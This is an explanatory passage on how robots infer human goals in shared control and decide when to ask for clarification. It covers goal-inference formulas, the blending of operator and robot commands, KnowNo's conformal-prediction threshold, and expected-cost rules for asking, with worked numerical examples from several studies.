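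Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people online. They gave 30 of them a set goal, getting ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, and let the other 31 choose their own tasks. In the set-goal group, the software cut the average list from 9.5 steps to 4.5. After the researchers moved objects around the simulated hospital, the original lists led to plans averaging 25.1 robot actions, compared with 17.8 for the lists that had gone through phase 4, a reduction of 29%. Among people who chose their own tasks, the reduction was 17%.

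The shorter lists were not always right. Only 21 of the 28 lists in the set-goal group (75%) achieved both results, and the average lengths for that group exclude the seven that didn't. Letting users review the software's cuts did not improve the success rate. The software can identify redundant steps, but if someone picks the wrong medicine, it leaves that step in the list.

It also removed steps that people wanted. In the group that worked with their own tasks, 40% of participants restored at least one. A participant in the other group said that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me", because people often make mistakes without exact instructions and a robot would probably make more. A list of results alone is a worse statement of intent for someone like that.

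The wording of participants' original requests did not reliably show whether the order of the steps mattered. The goal they were given did not specify an order for the two deliveries, yet 77% of participants used words such as "then" or "after" to describe it. One participant wanted patients to get their medicine before staff got their files. Another didn't mind which item the robot picked up first, because the two places were close together. A robot will sometimes wait unnecessarily if it treats every "then" as binding, and will sometimes make deliveries in the wrong order if it ignores the word.

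### A fixed list of plays or free language

The plays in IMPACT and the menu of actions in Distill reduce ambiguity by limiting what a person can ask for. This is frustrating when the list has no suitable entry, and one Distill participant could not express the intended task. IMPACT's operators faced a similar limit when they spoke. The error rate was 34% across everything they said, compared with 23% for phrases within the system's grammar, so they must have said a fair amount outside it.

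Designers can add plays, but each one gives operators more to learn and search through. IMPACT eased this with a menu that opened on the map and showed only the plays relevant to the chosen place or vehicle. Seven of the eight operators used it.

A fixed list of plays doesn't remove all ambiguity either. The leader may assume that "search river" includes looking inside moored boats, much as Shattuck's officers attached different meanings to "delay". Each play's name has one meaning in the software, which the operator has to learn. Operators probably spent some of IMPACT's day of training learning these meanings.

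Free language lets the leader ask for anything, including things nobody planned for, such as "Follow the man on the towpath, but drop back if he looks frightened." But the drone may misinterpret the order and fly off without any sign of a problem, whereas a leader choosing from a list of plays can at least tell when none of them suits.

Suppose the leader gives 40 orders in a day. With a fixed list, two of them match no play, and she steers by hand for six minutes each time, losing 12 minutes. With free language, the software misreads four. If she notices each mistake only after the drone has searched the wrong place for ten minutes, she loses 40 minutes. If the screen shows her how the software has read each order and she corrects a mistake in 30 seconds, she loses two minutes on those four orders, plus a few seconds checking each of the others. On these figures, whether free language saves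 time over a fixed list depends mainly on how soon she catches a misreading.

This favours a combination in which the leader speaks freely, a language model turns her words into a play with its settings, and she checks the result before the drones leave. Li and Porfirio suggest a similar approach, in which a language model produces the list of steps and Distill helps the user correct it. The question is a practical one because of the Pentagon's 2026 contest for commanding fleets in plain language.

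The check works only if the screen shows everything the leader asked for. "Search river" has a setting for distance from the school but none for whether a man looks frightened. If the language model drops that part of her request, she sees a completed play and may well approve it. The software should show her the words it couldn't fit into any setting, so she can steer that drone by hand or give the job to a volunteer.

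## Robot arms under shared control: inferring a goal from the operator's movements

A person using shared control steers a robot arm's hand with a joystick towards several objects on a table, and the software has to work out which object they want and help them reach it. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a disabled person who uses a robot arm on their wheelchair to help a roommate put away groceries. Steering without help is slow, because a joystick moves in only two or three directions and the hand has to arrive in the right place at the right angle.

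### From a movement to a probability

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, assume that people steer towards their goal fairly efficiently, though with some error. A long detour on the way to an object is then evidence that the person wants something else. In its simplest form, the rule for a possible goal g is

P(g | movement so far) ∝ P(g) × e^(−extra cost for g)

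P(g) is the prior probability of that goal, before the person moves. The extra cost is the cost of the movement so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the minimum cost of reaching it from the start. The software calculates the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two cups are on the table, each 50 cm from the person's hand, and the person moves the hand 20 cm, mostly towards the left cup. Every 10 cm of movement adds a penalty of 1.

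| | Left cup | Right cup |
|---|---|---|
| Movement so far | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Shortest distance still to go | 32 cm | 45 cm |
| Shortest distance from the start | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Extra distance | 2 cm | 15 cm |
| Extra cost | 0.2 | 1.5 |

With equal priors, the odds in favour of the left cup are e^(1.5 − 0.2) = e^1.3, or about 3.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.79.

That figure depends on the cost scale and the prior, both of which the designer chooses. The scale reflects how precisely the designer expects people to steer. With a cost of 1 for every 5 cm, the same movement would give odds of 13 to 1. If the right-hand cup is the only clean one and the software gives it a prior of 0.8, the odds at the original scale fall to roughly even.

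A cruder method picks whichever object is nearest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa compared it with the method that takes account of the starting point, using recordings of people steering an arm. The method that used the starting point identified the right object for much more of each movement. The cruder method was at a disadvantage because people always had to fetch the farther of two objects, but the difference was too large for this to explain all of it.

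The better method still fails in some layouts. If one cup stands directly behind another, a straight push is an efficient way to reach either, and a slight wobble makes the farther cup look more likely because it lengthens the path to that cup by less. Some people also moved the arm one joint at a time, which looks inefficient whatever their goal.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, warn that once the robot starts helping, it causes some of the robot hand's movement itself. Software that counted this movement as evidence would assign a higher probability to its guess simply because it had acted on it, so they infer the goal only from the operator's control inputs.

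### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa combine the person's command with the robot's by a weighted average:

command = (1 − α) × human + α × robot

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. If α is 0.3 and the person steers the hand straight ahead at 10 cm per second while the robot would steer it left at the same speed, the hand moves ahead at 7 cm per second and left at 3 cm per second.

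The weight α rises with the software's confidence, which could be the probability of the most likely goal or a simple measure of how close the hand is to that goal. A timid robot keeps α fairly low even when confidence is high, while an aggressive one takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

To compare the two kinds of help, Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to pick up objects with a robot arm. A camera tracked each student's posture, and the arm copied it. Each student tried both on easy and hard tasks, with right and wrong guesses by the robot about the goal. For the right guesses, the researchers told the robot the goal. For the wrong ones, the robot assumed the student wanted the nearer object until the student's movements came closer to the other.

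Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong guess added 30 seconds and a hard task added 23. Aggressive help was 19 seconds slower overall, but this average is misleading because the researchers made the robot guess wrong half the time. On hard tasks with a right guess, every student was faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot guesses wrong less than 16% of the time.

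That threshold is rough because it comes from eight people, but it shows how sure the robot must be of the goal before it helps aggressively. In the example with two cups, a robot that acted at a probability of 0.79 would be wrong 21% of the time, so it should wait for more movement from the operator before taking over.

The students mostly preferred whichever help was faster. But when the task was easy and the robot guessed correctly, some preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they had lost control. This is pleasant while the guess is right, but these students couldn't tell how much the robot was doing, which is a bad sign for calibrated trust. In the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that α should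 depend on the individual user as well as on the robot's confidence.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending towards the most likely goal gives little help at the start of a movement, when several goals are about equally likely. Javdani and colleagues noticed that some movements are useful whichever goal the person has. Suppose two cups are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Moving 5 cm straight ahead brings the hand 4.8 cm closer to both, so the robot can make that move without choosing between them.

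Their method scores each possible action a by its expected cost over all the goals:

Q(a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(a)

Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a and then reaching goal g in the best way. The robot favours actions with a low Q. If the hand is directly between the two cups, every move towards one is a move away from the other, and the robot must wait for the person to push the stick.

The calculation assumes the goal will become known at the next step. This makes it fast enough to run while the arm moves, but it also means the robot never acts just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people would probably find constant questions frustrating. That view is reasonable when the person is steering anyway and each push of the stick adds information, but the method would not suit a drone that has flown out of sight with an ambiguous order.

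In the researchers' user study, people steered a robot arm to grasp objects, once with this method and once with ordinary blending. They finished significantly faster with the new method and used the controls less. Yet they tended to say they preferred ordinary blending, citing a trade-off between speed and control. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people were happier with faster systems even if they gave up some control.

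One likely reason is that the robot planned as if the person would let go and leave it to finish the job, so the arm kept moving when nobody was touching the controls. An arm that starts moving by itself may save a few seconds, but I suspect few people would say they were in control of it.

### When the person fights the robot

In *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026), a user steers towards the upper right of a pill bottle, the software infers the wrong intention, and its help conflicts with the user's commands. If a person steers left at 10 cm per second and the robot steers right at the same speed, the blending rule moves the hand right at 4 cm per second when α is 0.7 and stops it when α is 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can break such a deadlock with another movement, except in contrived cases such as a robot that exactly cancels whatever the person does.

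When an aggressive robot heads for the wrong object, people notice quickly and push hard the other way. This lowers the software's confidence, so the robot gives way. The struggle is also easy to detect by comparing the robot's plan with the arm's actual motion, so a designer can have the robot back off early.

A simpler remedy is to keep the robot's share of control, α, small. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, set α to 0 until the probability of a goal exceeds 0.8, and then to 0.1. In the same tug-of-war, the hand would move left at 8 cm per second. If the person's movements point away from what every candidate goal would require, the robot stops helping.

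They also cap the probability of any goal at 0.95, which makes a mistake easier to undo. With the two cups, returning from 0.95 to even odds takes about 29 cm of movement inconsistent with the favoured cup being the goal. Returning from 0.999 would take 69 cm.

The operator can correct a wrong guess sooner if the robot makes the guess visible. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the arm exaggerates its path towards one object so that the movement would make little sense if it were heading for the object beside it. The researchers tested this in a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together. When they paused ordinary shared control halfway, participants could name the robot's inferred goal in 54% of trials, close to the 50% expected by chance. With exaggerated movement, participants could do so in at least 96%.

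On a real arm, 15 people used the controls 27% less with the exaggerated movement and rated it much more intuitive, although each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Some people in the simulation found the strongest version too assertive. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. An exaggerated movement towards the wrong object would be easier to spot but perhaps harder to resist.

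### Feeling the machine's intention

A robot can also communicate its guess through the controls. In haptic shared control, a motor in the joystick or steering wheel pushes towards the position the machine has selected, and the person feels the push and can follow or resist it. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, trace persistent problems with automation to people not understanding the machine, or the machine not understanding them. They note that design guidelines commonly say the two should communicate continuously, with the person keeping final authority.

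The push works like a spring. Suppose a joystick pushes with 1 newton for each centimetre between its position and the machine's target position. If they are 2 cm apart, the operator feels 2 newtons, about the weight of an apple. A designer can make the spring stiffer as the machine's confidence in its estimate of the goal rises.

*Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) used forces of this kind while a person and a machine put a peg into a hole together. The machine gave the person more control when it was likely to miss. The pair could handle position errors at least five times as large as the machine could alone, but took 28% (about 1.2 seconds) longer.

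Force can be ambiguous too, because a 4 cm gap with the spring at half stiffness produces the same 2 newtons as a 2 cm gap at full stiffness. The operator can't tell from the force alone whether the machine has high confidence in a small correction or low confidence in a large one.

A stiff spring also makes the system's wrong guesses tiring to resist. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control* (2020) describes a motorised steering wheel whose stiffness changes as the driver and the automation negotiate control. The adjustment proved most useful when the two disagreed, and a driver may have very little time to resolve such a disagreement.

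### Goals that nobody listed in advance

The calculation with the two cups works only if the person wants one of them. Older systems usually relied on a fixed list of goals, so if the person wanted the spoon, the software would still divide all the probability between the cups. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition* reduces this problem by using a camera to find the objects in each new scene.

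A robot can know which objects are present without knowing what the person wants to do with them. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone steering a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop may be closer, but the person almost certainly wants the pot. The Casper system uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to suggest plausible goals and choose between them. It runs the model several times and proposes an action only if enough of the answers agree. The person then accepts or refuses by pressing a key.

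Thirteen people used Casper for household tasks with several steps, such as fetching items from a shelf. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% when steering by hand. With two older methods of inferring goals, they succeeded in only 40.3% and 45.0% of trials, much less often than with no help.

Other systems blend the person's steering with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In a study of 14 people, *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached a success rate of up to 77.4% on a real robot, compared with 34.5% for people steering alone and 8.3% for the model alone. *Assistron* (2026) also steers such a model with the user's commands, without retraining it.

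Fu and colleagues compared their own method with Casper and SAPS. They ask a language model for likely goals again and again as the scene changes, so that once the oven is open, "put food in the oven" joins the list. The software stops collecting proposals when

1 − (proposals that came up only once / all proposals) ≥ 0.95

After 40 proposals, the software could stop sampling if only two goals had been proposed just once, and it would drop those two. This checks how thoroughly it has sampled the goals the language model can propose, but those may not include what the person wants. The software then uses the person's movements to update the probabilities of the remaining goals, much as in the cup example.

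Twelve people tried the systems with a joystick, and 11 preferred the new method. At least one participant complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that Casper kept interrupting with wrong guesses. Casper and SAPS had each done well in their own developers' studies, so the rankings probably depend a good deal on who chose the tasks. The complaints are more informative because they describe the same struggle for control that Dragan and Srinivasa saw in 2012.

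People liked the new method even though it was only about as fast as steering by hand. It mainly reduced the time they spent at the controls. In the study by Javdani and colleagues, people were faster with one system but tended to prefer the slower one. Exaggerated movements were also more popular despite being slower. These findings suggest that on short tasks people care more about keeping control and understanding the robot than about saving a few seconds.

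### Masked IRL: filling in "stay away"

An operator's movements can also clarify a verbal order. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) study a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. The user says "Stay away" and guides the arm along a curved path. The words don't specify what to avoid, and the path alone could mean that the user wants to protect the laptop, keep the mug near the person or just have the arm follow a curve.

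IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. Masked IRL has four steps:

1. The software calculates the shortest path between the start and end of the user's demonstration.
2. A language model compares the two paths and completes the instruction so that it explains the difference, for example as "Stay away from the laptop".
3. The language model marks which facts about the scene matter for that instruction. This is the mask.
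4. The software learns a scoring rule for paths, with a penalty if the score changes when an irrelevant fact changes.

Nineteen numbers, such as positions and angles, describe the scene. For the laptop instruction, only six matter: the three coordinates of the robot's hand and the three of the laptop. The penalty teaches the software to ignore the other 13 without deleting them, which is safer than deletion because the language model sometimes masks the wrong ones.

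Goal inference and Masked IRL both compare a movement with the shortest path. In the two-cup example of goal inference, a detour from the shortest path to a cup is evidence that the cup isn't the goal. In Masked IRL, the user has already shown where the mug should go, so a detour is evidence of what else the user cares about.

The completed instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. Using them raised the masks' F1 score from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for clear instructions. The method also needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that used language without masks.

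The errors are worrying because the software would often not detect them. It produced an average of only 1.12 readings per instruction, so when it was wrong, it had usually produced a single wrong reading. A robot that asks when several readings are plausible, as KnowNo does, would not have asked in those cases. The test was also fairly easy, with just six preferences, each about the distance to one object or person. Hwang and colleagues later tested their masks on a real arm with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, but that trial did not cover the ambiguous instructions.

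### Reaches and purposes

Inferring which cup someone is reaching for is fairly easy. The cups are in view, the evidence grows as the movement continues, and the person's grasp shows within seconds whether the guess was right.

Suppose there is only one cup, and the person wants either to drink from it or to wash it. Both purposes require the same reach, so the extra cost is the same for both and the odds from the movement are e^0, or 1 to 1. The software has only its prior to go on until the cup starts moving towards the person's mouth or the sink.

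*I See What You Want* (2026) describes a method that separately infers the current action and the mission it serves, using camera images and a record of completed actions. When the operator hands over control, the inferred mission becomes the robot's instruction. Misjudging the mission then does more harm than misjudging a single reach, because the robot may complete several steps before anyone notices.

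The same difficulty would arise if the rescue leader steered a drone along the east bank by hand and then let it take over. She might be looking for the canoeist or checking the flood wall for cracks, and her flight so far could fit either goal.

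## KnowNo: a robot that asks when an instruction has several plausible readings

When a person's words and movements fit several goals equally well, a robot can ask which one they mean, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule called KnowNo. A language model lists the actions an instruction could mean. The robot acts if only one of them passes a confidence threshold, and asks if several do. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used it for planning with language models before. Many later methods build on KnowNo by trying to fix one of its weaknesses.

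### From an instruction to a list of options

KnowNo has five steps:

1. An object detector describes the scene in text, for example by listing the drinks on a counter.
2. A language model reads this description and the instruction, and writes four different actions the robot might take.
3. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
4. The model answers which option is correct with a single letter, and the software records the probability the model assigned to each letter. These probabilities are the confidences.
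5. The software drops every option whose confidence is below the threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The multiple-choice format keeps sentence length from affecting the scores. A language model gives each successive word a probability, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these, so long sentences score lower than short ones whatever they mean. Scoring the letters that label the options avoids this, because all the letters have the same length. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, in a simulation with vague orders such as "a few blocks", the robot needed help every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

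### Setting the threshold

A language model's confidence scores are not reliable probabilities. A model may give its answers a confidence of 90% and be right only 70% of the time, so a designer who wants 85% success can't just set the threshold at 85%. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using examples with known answers.

The designer collects 400 example scenes and labels the correct action in each. Every example gets a score:

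score = 1 − confidence in the correct option

A high score means that the model gave the correct option little confidence. The software sorts the 400 scores from smallest to largest.

Suppose the designer allows errors in 15% of cases. When the robot meets a new scene, nobody has told it which option is correct, so it can't calculate the score. But if the new scene comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among the 400 known scores. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest is therefore k/401. The designer needs

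k/401 ≥ 0.85, so k ≥ 340.85

and the first whole number that works is 341. If q is the 341st smallest score, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. The correct option will be among them at least 85% of the time.

That 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 examples the designer might have collected. A set with too many easy scenes would produce a threshold that throws out too many correct options, and the robot would keep using that threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, which gives a 99% chance that the set they collected delivers at least 85%. With 400 examples, they set the threshold at about the 357th smallest score, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

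Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. A robot with an independent 85% chance of getting each of three steps right would complete all three only 61% of the time (0.85³). KnowNo therefore treats a whole sequence of steps as one example and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step.

### Two bowls and a microwave

Suppose calibration gave q = 0.70, so the software keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. Someone then tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". The confidences below are invented.

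| Option | Plastic and metal bowls on the counter | Only the plastic bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | not offered |
| Put the plastic bowl beside the microwave | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Put the apple in the microwave | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Put the apple beside the microwave | not offered | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.09 | 0.04 |

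When a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter, two options pass, so the robot asks which one the person wants. When only the plastic bowl is there, one option passes and the robot puts the bowl in the microwave.

The stricter version might raise q to 0.78, which lowers the cutoff to 0.22. If the metal bowl had a confidence of 0.25, the robot would ask under this cutoff, but under the first it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

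### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete tasks at the chosen rate, but only under certain conditions:

- New scenes and instructions come from the same source as the calibration examples.
- The object detector describes the scene correctly.
- The robot can carry out the action it chooses.
- The person answers its questions correctly.

The model's confidences don't have to be accurate. If a weaker model gives correct options low confidence, the calibration scores rise, the cutoff falls and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The robot still planned correctly in 87% of the kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of them, up from 67% with the main model.

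The first condition is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. A rescue team could calibrate its drones on 400 practice orders from calm days, but people phrase orders differently during a flood, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The last condition is also optimistic. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that research on correcting robots normally assumes that the person's guidance is useful.

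Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only an average. In one kitchen scene, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, and there were two drawers. Only the top drawer passed the threshold, so the robot did not ask. The person happened to want the top drawer, and the case counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues put it down to a bias in the language model towards top drawers. Someone who wanted the middle drawer would have got the wrong one without a question. A robot can be right in 85% of all cases and still do much worse on one kind of order. (RoboAbstention, a later benchmark, measures how often current models miss such ambiguities.)

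### Results with real robots

In the sorting trials, a robot arm put three toy foods onto two plates according to what a simulated person liked and disliked. The instructions revealed only some of those preferences. In the kitchen trials, a mobile robot fetched things, put them away or threw them out. Many of its instructions were ambiguous.

| | Sorting | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
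| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Task success with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Task success without help | 38% | 51% |
| Trials in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

The plans met both targets, but task success in the kitchen fell short because the robot managed the physical movements only about 86% of the time. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this weakness by having software predict the outcomes of several possible movements and adding the option "none of the above". If only that option passes the threshold, the robot asks for a correction to its movements, because getting an answer to a question wouldn't help it.

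The robot also asked for help often. Some of these requests were unavoidable, since a list of vegetables a person likes doesn't show whether they like peaches. A simpler method, which adds options until their confidences reach a chosen total, asked even more often for the same rate of correct plans, needing help in every sorting trial and 81% of the kitchen trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes retraining the language model itself so that conformal prediction calls for help less often.

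The number of questions per failure avoided is a better guide to whether asking was worthwhile. In the kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of trials and success rose by 25 percentage points, which is 2.7 questions per failure avoided. In the sorting trials, it asked at 58% of steps. If each trial had three steps, one for each food, it asked 1.7 questions per trial for a gain of 36 points, or nearly five questions per failure avoided. That is too many to keep a toy doughnut off the wrong plate, but well worth it to keep a metal bowl out of the microwave.

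Scores that ignore this difference can mislead. *PACT* (2026) rates robots by dividing their accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. By that measure, the kitchen robot would score higher if it never asked for help (0.51) than with KnowNo (0.76/1.67 ≈ 0.46).

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

KnowNo has a similar fault in that its threshold does not depend on how bad a mistake would be. With a 15% error allowance, bringing the wrong soda and starting a fire each count as one error.

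A designer could calibrate dangerous orders separately with a smaller allowance, but this takes more examples. With N examples and an allowance of 1%, the position of the threshold is 0.99 × (N + 1), rounded up. This can't exceed N, so the designer needs at least 99 labelled examples of dangerous orders, or 999 for an allowance of 0.1%. With fewer, the software has to keep every option, so the robot always asks.

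The expected-cost rule deals with the objection more directly. The robot should ask when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

Suppose answering a question takes the user half a minute. Fetching the wrong soda wastes three minutes, while ruining the microwave by heating the wrong bowl wastes 300 minutes in cleaning and shopping. If the robot has a 10% chance of being wrong, acting without asking wastes an average of 0.3 minutes for the soda and 30 minutes for the bowl. The robot should therefore fetch the soda without asking, but ask about the bowl. Asking saves time on average when the chance of error is above one in six (0.5/3) for the soda, or one in 600 (0.5/300) for the bowl.

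*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in much the same way, asking when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if they knew everything. A question is also more disruptive when the operator is busy or has just answered another one. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for asking is high immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

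The simple rule assumes that the answer will be right. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, drop this assumption. They simulated a robot arm that fails at a task, for example by dropping an object, and must find the cause before trying again. Squeezing harder helps if the grip was weak, but a heavy object needs a different lift. One retry costs 1, choosing the wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, then

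- cost of acting = 1 + 10(1 − p) = 11 − 10p
- cost of asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80%, it should act, because the expected loss is 4.8 if it asks and 3.0 if it acts. The break-even point is about 59%, compared with 70% under the simple rule, which assumes the person always answers correctly. Unreliable answers make questions less valuable, so the robot should ask less often.

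The rule also needs a trustworthy estimate of p, and KnowNo has the advantage here because its guarantee holds even when the model's confidences are inaccurate. Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open vision-language models and found that the models' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether they were right. The models also did not respond sensibly when the researchers varied the stated penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10. Three of them asked every time at every penalty, and another asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when the penalty was low. The researchers recommend measuring a model's accuracy on test cases and letting separate software apply the rule.

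*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes software of this kind for instructions that may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The penalty is 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction and 20 for acting on an unsafe one. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may talk the robot into carrying it out.

KnowNo's threshold can't distinguish the chance that an instruction is ambiguous from the chance that it is unsafe, even when the two call for different responses. Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear. If the other 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for acting and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for asking, so the robot acts. If the 10% is the chance that it is unsafe, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for acting and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks.

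Derner compared the cost rule with a KnowNo-style rule on written instructions, without a moving robot. On household instructions like those used for calibration, the average cost per instruction was 0.28 with the cost rule and 0.40 with the KnowNo-style rule. In two unfamiliar settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, the two rules were practically equal. On a third set, about finding things in a smart home, the KnowNo-style rule did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The measure favours the cost rule because that rule is designed to minimise the cost being measured. The objection to KnowNo is therefore right in principle, but on this evidence the practical gain is modest and doesn't clearly carry over to new settings.

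KnowNo also needs the probability of each letter, which many current commercial models don't provide. For the comparison, Derner had to build a substitute by putting the same question to a model ten times and adding its ratings of ambiguity, impossibility and risk. This takes eleven model responses for every decision.

### Looking again before asking

As with the drones over the river, looking again can settle doubts about the scene but not about what the user wants. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) applies this distinction to a robot arm with a camera near its hand. After each view, a vision-language model decides whether to look from another angle, ask the user or pick an object.

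The researchers tried four methods once in each of nine tabletop scenes. One method could move the camera and ask questions, one guessed from the first view, and two asked questions based on the first view alone.

In five scenes the right object was in view but an important detail was not, such as the letter on top of a box. The robot that could look picked the right object all five times without asking, while the guessing robot was right twice. The two asking methods were also right all five times, with one question per scene. Looking avoided these questions but took between one and 16 extra views per scene. The robot needed 16 to tell which of two books with the same title was the first volume. By the expected-cost rule it should probably have asked, since a user standing at the table could have pointed to the book in a couple of seconds.

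Looking was more useful in two scenes where the requested medicine was outside the first view. Only the robot that moved its camera found it. The other robots could choose only from the boxes they had already seen, so no answer about those boxes could have helped.

In the remaining two scenes, the user hadn't said which of three medicines to fetch, so the robot had to ask. Reading the labels first let it ask in a much safer way. One of the methods with a fixed camera asked whether the user meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". The robot that had moved closer listed the three medicines by name, and the user answered that they wanted one for stomach and intestinal problems.

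Nine scenes with one trial per method are too few to establish success rates, and the study didn't compare how long looking and asking took. Other systems limit or penalise looking. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the robot stops after a fixed number of viewpoints. In *ESearch-R1*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to choose between asking, checking its memory of earlier observations and going to look. The penalty is 1 per unit of distance moved and 0.01 for checking memory. It is 0.5 for the first question and rises by 0.1 with each further one, because users tire of answering. Training cut the total penalty by about half compared with standard methods, though the size of the reduction depends on the penalty values the researchers chose.

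A robot can also consult sensors other than its camera. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a simple classifier using force measurements from the wrist and gripper correctly identified why the arm had dropped an object in 99% of cases, compared with only about 55% using pictures. The gap is partly due to the simulation's design, since its pictures didn't show weight or grip strength. Still, when the researchers gave the force readings to the six models as ten lines of text, four of them began to do better than always guessing the most common cause. A person watching from across the room might not have known why the object fell.

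### Choosing a question people can answer

KnowNo's guarantee depends on people answering its questions correctly, but the method does little to make those questions easy to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) addresses this problem for requests such as "bring me a book" when several books are in view.

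The software first looks for the feature that would narrow the choice most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for N equally likely objects is log₂ N bits. With four books, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose two of the books are large and two are small, but all four have different colours. Asking about size would leave two possible books, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking about colour would leave only one, which removes both bits, so the robot asks about colour.

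Two features often identify the objects equally well, as the titles and colours of the four books would. The software then picks the feature that people remember best, based on a survey in which 1,200 people looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ranked the object's features. Printed text and colour generally ranked near the top, and size ranked last for every kind of object. People ranked text first for books, so this robot would ask about the title.

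The researchers tested the first question the robot would ask, using 120 photographed scenes and people recruited online. The answers led to the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model wrote its own question freely and 73.7% when it had to choose a single feature by itself. People also found the robot's questions easiest to answer.

The test favoured the method because it used only scenes in which one well-chosen feature was enough. It also didn't include a version that used information gain without the memory ranking, so we can't tell how much the survey contributed. Participants could see the picture, whereas someone calling from the next room would have to remember what the book looks like. Terashima and colleagues suggest combining their method with KnowNo, so that KnowNo would decide when to ask and their method would word the question.

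The robot still has to understand the reply. In most of Pathak and Krishna's trials, the simulated person named the cause of the failure in the same words as the robot's list of options. They then gave the same information in everyday speech, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Two of the four models did about as well as before, but the other two fell from 79% to 54% correct and from 77% to 48%. Offering the user a short list of options, as KnowNo does, reduces the risk of misunderstanding, since most people will answer by repeating one of them.

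## RoboAbstention: whether current AI models notice unclear instructions

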